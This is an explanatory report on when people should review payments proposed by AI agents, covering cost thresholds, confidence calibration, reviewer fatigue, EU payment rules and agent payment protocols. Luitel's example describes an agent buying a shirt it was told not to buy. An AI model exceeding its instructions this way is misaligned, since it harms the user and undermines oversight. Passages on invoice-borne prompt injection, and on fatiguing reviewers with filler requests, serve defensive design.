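Some payments need a person because the validator can't tell what a document is. A scanned page might be an invoice or a reminder about an earlier one, and a person who knows the supplier may see the difference at once. Other payments need a person because two sources conflict, as when Northgate's PDF is for 12,840 euros and the ledger lists 12,480. Ordinary code finds that conflict by comparing the values, so detecting it doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

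The most dangerous payments may involve no doubt or conflict. If a fraudster has already replaced Northgate's bank account, the records all match, and a model will probably return "pay" with high confidence. The company therefore needs a fixed rule, written in code, that requires a person to review every payment to a new payee or a changed account, whatever the validator concludes. Such a rule is also harder to attack, because text hidden in an invoice may raise a model's confidence but can't change the date on which somebody entered the account in the ledger.

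An agent can use both uncertainty and fixed rules as triggers. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, describes an agent that closes low-scoring alerts about suspicious trades by itself. It sends alerts to a person if they have an unknown pattern, which makes them uncertain, or if they involve a restricted security, which triggers a fixed rule.

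*AESP*, the payment protocol whose budget checks appeared earlier, lets the owner limit an agent to a list of approved addresses. Adding an address requires the owner's explicit approval, and clearing the whole list requires a fingerprint or face scan. A separate "first-payment review" checks only whether the agent has ever made a payment under the policy, not whether it has paid this payee before. Once an agent had paid Northgate, the review would let through its first payment to a new payee, and only the address list would stop it.

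### When is a review worth its cost?

For the remaining payments, the company can compare the cost of a review with the loss it is likely to prevent. Let p be the probability that the payment is wrong, L the loss if it goes out, r the share of wrong payments that the reviewer catches, and c the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, the company spends c and still loses p(1 − r)L on average, because the reviewer misses some errors. A review is worthwhile if

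c + p(1 − r)L < pL, which simplifies to p × r × L > c

Suppose a review takes five minutes and costs 4 euros, at 48 euros an hour, and the reviewer catches every error. INV-204 should go to a person if the chance of an error is above 4/12,480, or about 0.03%. For a 60-euro refund, the threshold is 4/60, or 6.7%. If the reviewer catches only half the errors, both thresholds double, to 0.06% and 13.3%. A worse reviewer should therefore receive fewer payments, because each review prevents less loss for the same 4 euros.

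Money sent to a thief is lost in full, but the loss from a duplicate payment can be smaller. If Northgate returns nine out of ten duplicates, the expected loss from a duplicate of INV-204 is 1,248 euros and the threshold rises to 0.32%. Reviewers also stop some sound payments by mistake. If that happens to 2% of them and each delay costs 50 euros, a review costs about 5 euros instead of 4.

The idea predates language models. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces it to Chow, who in 1970 worked out the best trade-off between making errors and declining to decide. Researchers now call the general approach *selective prediction*. A system decides only the cases it is likely to get right, and its developers report the share of cases it decides and its error rate on those cases.

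It is hard to measure p, because a threshold of 0.03% is one error in 3,120 payments and few companies can measure an error rate that small. Suppose a company carefully rechecks 20 randomly chosen "pay" verdicts a day and finds no errors in 100 working days. By the 3/n rule of thumb, the true rate is probably below 0.15%. That is low enough to pay a 60-euro refund without review, but not INV-204. For INV-204, the company would need to recheck 9,360 payments without finding an error, which would take almost two years. A cautious company that knew only the 0.15% figure would review every payment above about 2,670 euros, which is far less than the average payment in Coupa's deployment.

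### Can the model supply the probability?

Using the validator's own confidence score to decide which payments go to a person is less expensive, but the scores were a poor guide to safety in a study by Zheng and colleagues. Their models gave a confidence score with every proposed action, and the scores separated safe actions from unsafe ones about as well as chance, with AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.57 across the models. The two larger models did no better, at 0.49 and 0.53. The models put 87% of their proposals in the highest of ten confidence bands, so the scores vary too little for a company to set a useful threshold. On average, stated confidence differed from actual accuracy by about 37 percentage points.

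All of these were open models working on computer administration tasks, and a stronger model might judge its own reading much better. But it would still fail this test, which required the models' confidence to reflect changes they couldn't see. Suppose the validator reads INV-204 at 09:00 on two mornings, and on one of them a thief replaces the account at 09:20. The model has the same information at 09:00 on both mornings, so its confidence can't indicate whether the account will change, and only the second check at 09:40 can detect the replacement.

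Confidence could still help with the other question, whether the validator has understood the document. Gupta (2026) tested this in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* on 47,837 IT help desk requests in eight categories. The penalty was 0 for sending a ticket to the right team, 1 for asking a person and 5 for sending it to the wrong team. With those invented penalties and a person who is always right, a ticket should go to a person if the chance of sending it to the wrong team is above 20%.

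The method worked well with conventional classifiers trained on 33,486 labelled tickets. Gupta chose each classifier's threshold on one set of tickets and tested it on another. The simplest classifier sent 70.5% of the tickets to a team by itself and chose the right team for about 95% of those. The share of all tickets that went to the wrong team fell from 15.3% to 3.5%, and the average cost fell by 38.1%. For the other three classifiers, the average cost fell by between 35.5% and 37.3%.

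The simplest classifier's best threshold was a score of 0.60, not the 0.80 implied by the costs, because its scores understated its accuracy. Gupta's figures imply that it was right on about 73% of tickets scoring between 0.50 and 0.60 and about 85% of those scoring between 0.60 and 0.70, so the best threshold was close to where its accuracy crossed 80%. Finding that point required labelled tickets.

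Language models did badly on the same task. Gupta tested four of them, each with and without examples in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini with examples gave every ticket a confidence of 100% and was right on 45.9%. Gupta then recalibrated the scores by replacing each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that level on separate tickets. This nearly removed the average gap between confidence and accuracy, but it changed all of GPT-4o-mini's scores from 100% to 48%, so they still couldn't be used to choose which tickets to check. At the 80% threshold, seven of the eight set-ups sent every ticket to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, handled 19 of 1,000 tickets without a person and got them all right.

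The comparison puts the language models at a disadvantage because they were given at most 24 examples and no definitions of the categories, only their names. They were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Agreement between the eight set-ups helped somewhat, as the share that gave the same answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.77. A payments team could use disagreement between models as a reason for review, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, since similar models make similar mistakes.

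Other methods add a statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, the best-known family, uses held-out examples to set limits on error without assuming a particular probability distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method with a similar aim that works with any uncertainty score. It tries different cut-offs on labelled examples, calculates a cautious upper estimate of the error rate among answers scoring below each one, and picks the highest cut-off whose estimate is within the target. With high probability, the error rate among the answers it accepts then stays within the target.

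That would suit the validator's routine work, such as matching invoice lines to orders. But the guarantee applies to accepted answers on average, not to each payment, so the few errors it allows could all fall on the largest invoices. It also assumes that new cases resemble the labelled ones. A fraudster can deliberately break that assumption by inventing a new kind of invoice, which is another reason to keep the fixed rules.

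Some researchers avoid confidence scores. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), one model defends its answer step by step, and another searches for weaknesses and returns "accept", "challenge" or "reject". A "challenge" could send the payment to a person along with the specific objection, which is more useful to a reviewer than a score of 0.71.

### How much can people review?

A company that makes 10,000 payments a day and reviews 3% of them has 300 to review. At five minutes each, the reviews take 25 hours, which is full-time work for about four people and costs 1,200 euros a day. If 1% of the reviewed payments are wrong, the team should approve 297 and stop 3.

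People are bad at reviewing an agent's payment requests. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes *approval fatigue*, in which people who must approve one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It also describes *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest experiment on whether people refuse dangerous requests from an agent. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work with a coding agent that asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one of the commands with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

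Anthropic has an interest in the result, which it published to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers also worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, whereas an accounts clerk might be more careful with the company's money. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% would change the routing rule a great deal. The threshold for INV-204 would rise to 0.24%, and a 60-euro refund would be worth reviewing only if it had at least a 49% chance of being wrong.

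Asking people less often isn't enough. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action separately, and another relied on an automated reviewer. People in the third group wrote their own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

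The group with rules saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but its rate of blocking unwanted actions was 20.1 percentage points below that of the group that reviewed every action by hand. People had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. Users had approved 133 of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group. A company that writes "ask a person about changed bank accounts" could have the same problem. A more specific rule, such as "don't pay a changed account until somebody has confirmed it by phone", settles in advance what the reviewer has to do.

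*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. An automated guard scores 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult, and sends the riskiest to the reviewer. The reviewer catches everything up to a certain number of reviews, after which the catch rate falls by two percentage points with each review, to a minimum of 20%. The table shows how many dangerous actions got through.

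| Reviews before fatigue | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Missed if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, reviewing everything was worse than reviewing about two-thirds. This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan presents it as a reason to study real reviewers, not as a finding about them. But it reveals a cost that the routing rule leaves out, because each extra review slightly reduces the attention given to all the others. Suppose the 300 reviewed payments contain 15,000 euros of expected losses, and one more review lowers the catch rate by 0.01 percentage points. That adds 1.50 euros in missed errors, raising the cost of the extra review from 4 euros to 5.50.

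An attacker can exploit reviewer fatigue by sending many harmless but odd-looking requests before the harmful one. In Turan's simulation, where the reviewer tired after 25 reviews, a guard that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 filler requests. A guard that sent 26% resisted the attack until about 100 filler requests. For payments, the filler could be dozens of small invoices with trivial discrepancies, so a sudden rise in reviews of one supplier's invoices should trigger an alert.

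Some companies already argue for fewer reviews. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). The danger of keeping the current number of reviews is that overloaded reviewers can stop checking properly long before anything visibly fails, and may eventually lose the skills the work requires, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns.

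Turan excludes bank fraud from the argument because fraud eventually comes to light, so a company can measure both its software and its people against the truth. A payments team can do this without waiting for a real fraud by putting a few false invoices into the review queue each week, making sure the executor can't pay them, and counting how many the reviewers stop. This gives the company its own value for r. If approval logs show reflexive acceptance, Hsu and colleagues would treat them as disproof of a claim that a person really supervises the agent.

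### What should the reviewer see?

Reviewers can't catch an error that the approval screen doesn't show. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging or mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request for approval was uninformative, usually because it showed a command and not what the command would do to the files. The equivalent for payments would be a button labelled "Approve INV-204".

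Anthropic found that users of its coding agent rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but they also give the reader something to judge. If somebody has changed Northgate's bank account, the review screen for INV-204 could contain the following.

| On the screen | Why the reviewer needs it |
|---|---|
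| "Bank account changed", with the date and the name of the person who changed it | Directs attention to the reason for the review |
| The old and new account numbers in full | Shows exactly what changed |
| The phone number that the company had for Northgate before the change | A number from the new letter might reach the fraudster |
| The invoice, order and delivery record beside the ledger's values | Lets the reviewer judge the originals |
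| "This will send 12,480.00 euros to the new account today" | States the effect of approving |
| The validator's verdict, hidden until the reviewer has recorded a view | Keeps the verdict from influencing the reviewer |

The last row is a precaution against *anchoring bias*. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains, people are more likely to agree with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Hiding the system's decision slows reviews a little and may annoy reviewers, so a company could do this only for large payments and changed accounts.

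Ordinary code should fill in the reviewer's screen from the company's records. If a model writes a summary instead, text hidden in the invoice can shape what the reviewer reads. The *Singapore Consensus* cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, in which harmless-looking summaries exploit automation bias.

If the account has changed, the approve button should stay inactive until the reviewer records who at Northgate confirmed the new number and when. Without that confirmation, even a careful reviewer sees only a valid account number on the screen.

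### What happens if nobody answers?

In *AESP*'s design for the queue, the software creates a review request when none of the owner's policies permits a payment. The request contains the proposed payment, the agent's identity, the rule that the payment broke, one of four urgency levels and a deadline. The owner can approve, reject or modify the payment, and signs the answer on a personal device. The software verifies that signature before it signs the payment, so a compromised agent can't forge an approval.

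A request fails if nobody answers it within 30 minutes, unless the owner changes the deadline. Failure is the right default, because otherwise an attacker could send a payment at night and have it approved when nobody responded. Thirty minutes is less suitable for invoices. If INV-204 reached the manager at 09:10, it would expire at 09:40, perhaps while she was still on the phone to Northgate. A company could allow a working day, send a reminder halfway through and then pass the request to a second reviewer.

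AESP records expired requests separately from rejected ones. A request expires when nobody looks at it, whereas a rejection means that somebody judged the payment to be wrong. After an expiry, the invoice should stay unpaid but return to the queue, with a warning if its due date is near.

The owner can also freeze an agent, which rejects all its waiting requests and blocks new ones. Freezing doesn't recall payments that the software has already signed and released.

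The protocol's designer acknowledges that urgency levels and deadlines are its only defences against approval fatigue. The paper gives the example of an attacker who triggers 50 requests in 30 minutes. At five minutes each, one person could handle six before the rest expired. Answering all 50 would mean deciding one every 36 seconds. The planned evaluation therefore counts requests sent to a person as workload, not as attacks stopped. No results have appeared yet.

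### Approval is not the last step

Once the reviewer approves INV-204, code should write a new handoff with the values and version number that were on the screen. The executor should check it like any other handoff, because the ledger may have changed while the payment awaited approval. If approved payments skipped re-verification, the payments with the most warning signs would get the weakest final check. An attacker would have a reason to trigger a review, get an honest approval for a genuine invoice, and change the account a minute later. AESP deals with wallets instead of invoices, so a company that adopted its queue would have to add its own check against the ledger.

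When a reviewer modifies a payment, someone with permission to edit invoices should correct the ledger, and the validator should then check the new version from the beginning. Re-verification alone isn't enough because if the reviewer lowers the amount from 12,480 to 11,980 euros to reflect a credit note, the ledger still lists 12,480, and the executor will refuse the payment.

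## How do payment law and agent payment standards tie an approval to a payment?

Most of the checks described so far use the company's own records and software. Banks and payment networks add other checks, but the company can't rely on them all equally. EU payment law binds every bank within its scope, whereas a published standard such as Google's Agent Payments Protocol protects a payment only if the parties have adopted it. Mastercard's statements about its Verifiable Intent system are claims about its own product.

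### Dynamic linking

Suppose the company's treasurer pays INV-204 by hand on the bank's website at 09:40. EU law normally requires the bank to apply *strong customer authentication*, which means she must prove her identity with at least two of three things: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as a phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. This produces an authentication code, which the bank may accept only once.

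Article 5 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires *dynamic linking*, which ties that code to the payment. The bank must make the treasurer aware of the amount and the payee, and the code must be specific to both. If either changes, the code becomes invalid.

| Change after the treasurer authenticates | Is the code still valid? |
|---|---|
| The amount goes from 12,480 to 12,840 euros | No |
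| Another payee replaces Northgate | No |
| Somebody reuses the code for a second payment | No, it works only once |
| A manager puts the invoice on hold in the ledger | Yes |

The code does much the same job as the digest in the handoff, but it protects only what the treasurer authenticates at 09:40, while the digest protects the values that the validator read at 09:00. If a thief replaced Northgate's account number in the ledger at 09:20 and the treasurer copies the new number into the bank's form, the code will be valid for a payment to the thief.

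The bank must also protect the information it displays while she authenticates. This addresses the weakness exploited in the Bybit theft, where the signers' screen misrepresented the transaction. The duty covers the authentication process, so it doesn't protect her if the company's own accounting software shows her the wrong account.

### Batches and exemptions

For a batch, the code has to be specific only to the total amount and the payees. Suppose a batch pays 12,480 euros to Northgate and 9,000 to the supplier of INV-311. If a software fault swaps the two amounts, Northgate would receive 3,480 euros too little, but the total and the payees would stay the same, so the batch rule alone wouldn't invalidate the code. The regulation separately requires the bank to protect the amount and payee throughout the authentication, but a swap in the company's software before then would go unnoticed.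 The company should therefore compare each payment in the batch file with its handoff.

Linking a code to a long list of payees can also be difficult. One batch file might contain thousands of different account numbers, according to a question submitted to the European Banking Authority.

The rules apply to companies as well as consumers, but Article 17 lets a bank skip strong customer authentication for dedicated payment systems that only business customers can use. The authorities must be satisfied that those systems are at least as secure as the law requires. An executor that sends files directly to the bank, with nobody present to enter a password, may well use such a system. If so, there may be no authentication code for INV-204, and the company should find out how the bank protects the file instead.

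Another exemption covers trusted payees. The treasurer must authenticate to put Northgate on the bank's list, but the bank may then accept payments to Northgate without a new code. Article 13 sets no maximum amount for these payments, so if an executor wrote 124,800 euros instead of 12,480, the bank might not object. Other exemptions cover payments of up to 30 euros, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments that the bank rates as low-risk based on its own analysis.

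### When will the rules change?

The EU has agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation and a directive to replace its current payment services law. Member states' ambassadors approved the agreement on 22 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The final texts appeared the next day, and Clifford Chance expected formal adoption by late spring or early summer in *Impact of PSD3* (2026).

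Most of the new regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, and its articles on verifying payees after 27 months, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. If the regulation had been published on 1 June 2026, most of it would apply from 21 March 2028 and the payee articles from 21 September 2028. For now, a company therefore has to plan for dynamic linking under the 2018 regulation.

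### Verification of payee

Northgate's account number was already false at 09:00, so rereading the ledger would not expose the error. The bank that holds the account has better evidence because it knows the account holder's name. EU law now requires banks to check that name before a transfer.

The requirement comes from the Instant Payments Regulation, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024). For INV-204, the company's bank sends the name "Northgate Ltd" and the account number to the payee's bank, which compares the name with its own records. Better Regulation's *Article 5c Verification of the payee in the case of credit transfers* (2024) requires this check after the payer supplies the payee's details and before the payer can authorise the transfer, whichever channel the payer uses.

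Banks have had to offer the check since 9 October 2025, according to FF News' *Pan-European Verification of Payee Ready by December*. It covers both ordinary and instant euro transfers between payment accounts. PwC Legal notes exceptions, such as transfers to loan accounts or to banks in countries that don't use the euro and aren't yet subject to the rules. Business customers may also opt out when they submit several payments as a package, so a company that pays in batches should make sure it hasn't opted out.

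The possible answers are "match", "close match", "no match" and "other". The payer may still go ahead after a close match or no match. An executor could easily ignore the warning, so its code should pay automatically only after a match and send every other case to a person.

In the earlier example, where a fraudster talked a clerk into replacing Northgate's account number, the payee's bank should answer "no match" if the new account is in the fraudster's name. A name check would probably also have exposed the purchase ledger clerk in Worcester, who used her own bank details, had it been in place. It wouldn't expose a fraudster who had opened an account in the name of a company called Northgate Ltd, and it doesn't test whether the payer owes the money or has already paid it.

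The payee's bank decides what counts as a match and is liable for the answer it gives. Banks may apply different criteria, according to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025), so the same abbreviation could get "match" from one bank and "close match" from another.

Some legitimate payments also fail. For example, Northgate might sell its unpaid invoices to a finance company (a factor) and ask customers to pay the factor. The invoice would then carry Northgate's name and the factor's account number. PayTechLaw's *Verification of Payee (VoP) under the Instant Payment Regulation (EU)* suggests registering alternative names or keeping a list of approved exceptions. Because a thief could try to get an account onto that list, adding one should require the same phone call as any other change of account.

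Who bears the loss depends on where the check failed. Banks are generally not liable when a payer supplies the wrong account number. But Mondaq's *New EU regulation making euro instant payments available has been published* explains that the payer's bank must refund a payment that went wrong because it failed to verify the payee. If the payee's bank caused the failure, it must compensate the payer's bank. A company that pays after a clear "no match" will therefore probably bear the loss itself.

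The new Payment Services Regulation may remove that choice. TechRadar's *EU clamps down on online fraud and hidden fees* reports that under the agreement, a payment must be rejected if the name and account don't match. That would stop more fraud, but it would also make it more important to register the names of factors correctly.

### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

EU law assumes that a payer sees a payment and authorises it. On 16 September 2025, Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a published specification for purchases in which an agent acts for the payer. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a potential attacker because AP2's designers consider it infeasible to prevent prompt injection.

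The user's permission takes the form of a signed record called a *mandate*. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes the following steps for a purchase where the user is present:

1. The merchant signs the final basket.
2. The shopping agent sends the details to a *trusted surface*, a screen that ordinary code controls, where the user approves them.
3. The trusted surface signs a *checkout mandate* for the merchant and a *payment mandate* for the companies that handle the money. Both contain a digest of the signed basket.
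4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token for that purchase.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current basket, and its payment processor checks that the token belongs to it.

These checks must run in ordinary code, even at a company that uses an agent to communicate. If the merchant adds an item or raises the price after the user approves, the digest of the latest basket no longer matches and the merchant must return an error. The payment mandate also contains the payee and the amount, so changing either invalidates the signature.

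When the user is absent, the trusted surface signs an *open mandate* with limits instead of a final basket. A user might allow an agent to buy a particular pair of shoes once the price drops below $100. The agent later signs a *closed mandate* for a specific purchase, and the other parties check it against the limits. If the price rises from $80 to $95, the agent can still buy the shoes without asking again, but it can't if the price rises to $105. If a party doesn't recognise one of the limits, it must treat the limit as unmet, and the merchant can ask the user to approve the purchase directly.

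AP2 can also limit a series of purchases to a total budget. The company that checks the limit must compare the new total with the maximum and, after approval, add the amount to the running total. As with the team's daily limit, this is safe only if both happen in one atomic step. AP2 prohibits the agent from signing two overlapping purchases under one open mandate, but its *Security and Privacy Considerations* permits the other parties to reject the second purchase without requiring them to, which is weak protection when the agent itself is a potential attacker.

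AP2 fits supplier invoices less well than shopping. Its payee record contains an identifier, a name and optionally a website, but no bank account number. A card payment doesn't need one because the merchant's processor already has the merchant's bank details. If a company used AP2 for INV-204, the mandate would name Northgate but wouldn't protect the account ending 7731. AP2's documentation lists real-time bank transfers as a future addition.

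Version 0.2 also contains errors that could affect payment amounts. It defines the maximum price as a whole number of cents, but one example sets a maximum of 100.50. Another uses 20000 as the limit for a purchase of $199. A program that read 20000 as dollars would permit a payment 100 times too large. Both sides should therefore test the limits with a real price before relying on them.

More than sixty partners supported AP2 at its launch, according to *The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, but a list of partners doesn't measure use. AP2's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that its sample agents work with imitation payment providers and that the specification will be developed further at FIDO, an industry association for authentication standards. The 25 August 2026 version of *AP2 Mandates*, part of the UCP standard for online shopping by agents, includes AP2 as an optional extension.

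### What the card companies claim

Mastercard's Verifiable Intent has a similar purpose. PYMNTS describes it as a tamper-resistant record, made before the agent acts, of what a person authorized it to do. Mastercard's chief digital officer, Pablo Fourez, argues that everyone needs facts when something goes wrong.

A record made in advance could help settle a dispute over a wrong price or payee. It prevents the wrong payment only if someone compares the record with the charge before the money moves. PYMNTS doesn't report who makes that comparison in Mastercard's system, or what happens if the basket changes. PYMNTS also describes Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol. The protocol lets a merchant confirm that an agent is approved and links that agent to the payment details, but an approved agent can still buy the wrong thing.

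### Can the records link a charge to a task?

Accurate records can still leave a dispute unresolved. In an example from *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (Luitel, 2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The retailer can show an order from the user's account, the agent's provider can show the instruction not to buy, and the payment service can show the charge, but nothing in these records links the charge to the task.

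This can happen because the agent may still hold an access token that the user approved weeks earlier. The retailer sees a valid token, while the new instruction stays with the agent's provider. Luitel, who teaches artificial intelligence at the University of the Cumberlands, lists five requirements for solving the problem:

- a verifiable connection between the user's account, the agent and the task
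- limits specific to that task
- a link between the records of all the companies involved
- a check before each action
- records that reveal any later alteration

Luitel accepts that AP2 meets some of these requirements. A merchant that required a checkout mandate would not sell the shirt to an agent without one. But if the user had signed an open mandate for a shirt the day before and it hadn't expired, the agent could use it for today's search, because the specification lets the agent choose which mandate applies. The signatures would be valid and the price within the limit. AP2 recommends making open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

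The other objection is that AP2 doesn't decide who bears a loss, how long companies must keep the evidence or how anyone retrieves it. Retention and retrieval are indeed outside the specification's scope. AP2's designers say the signed mandates give a card network evidence for settling a dispute. This evidence helps when the basket differs from what the user signed, but it doesn't show which instruction was in force when the agent used an old mandate.

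A company can solve more of this problem inside its own pipeline, because it controls most of the records. It can store the handoff's single-use identifier in the validator's log, the ledger and the outbox. An auditor could then trace the payment for INV-204 to one verdict, whereas the invoice number alone might lead to several.

American lawmakers have only begun to address the issue. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced on 21 July 2026, would require many agents that act for users to keep real-time records of their actions. According to Luitel, the bill wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

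### The Agentic Risk Standard

Some researchers assume that agents will make wrong payments and ask who should pay for them. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes the Agentic Risk Standard, which sets out how to hold money and compensate users when an agent fails. According to Lichtenberg's *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (2026), the researchers come from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and the companies Virtuals Protocol and T54 Labs.

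The standard treats each task as a job under a signed agreement. For work such as writing a report, the user's fee is held in *escrow* until somebody verifies the result. A job in which the agent handles the user's own money is riskier, because the agent needs the money before anyone can check the outcome. For those jobs, the standard lets the user bring in an *underwriter*, who assesses the risk, charges a premium and reimburses the user if the agent fails. The agent's provider may also have to deposit collateral before the agent gets access to the money.

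Setting the premium is the difficult part. Suppose an underwriter knows only that the error rate is probably below 0.15%, the figure from the earlier example of 2,000 rechecked payments. To cover that rate, it would have to charge 18.72 euros for INV-204, before its own costs and profit, compared with 4 euros for a human review in that example. Better measurements could lower the premium, but they would also help the company decide which payments to review. One faulty model update could also cause losses for many customers at once, so an underwriter couldn't treat their risks as independent.

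The evidence for the standard comes from a simplified simulation. Underwriting reduced users' losses, but it involved trade-offs between protecting users, keeping the underwriter solvent and limiting the burden on merchants. The researchers acknowledge that they still need measurements of how often agents fail in realistic conditions.

### What each approach checks

| Approach and status | What it ties together | Who checks, and when | What remains unchecked |
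|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic linking (EU law) | An authentication code, the amount and the payee; for a batch, the total and the payees | The payer's bank, when it receives the code | Whether the ledger was correct, and each amount within a batch |
| Verification of payee (EU law) | The payee's name and the account number | The payee's bank, before the payer authorises the transfer | The amount, the debt and any earlier payment |
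| Agent Payments Protocol (published specification, version 0.2) | The user's approval or limits, the basket, the payee and the amount | The merchant, credential provider and payment processor, before the purchase completes | Whether the mandate belongs to the current task |
| Verifiable Intent (company's claim) | A person's authorization and the agent | PYMNTS reports a record before the agent acts, but not who checks it | PYMNTS doesn't report what happens after a change |
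| Agentic Risk Standard (research proposal) | The user's money and an agreement on who covers a loss | An underwriter, before the agent gets the money | Whether the payment is correct |

None of these approaches requires anyone to reread the company's ledger, so the executor still has to do that itself.
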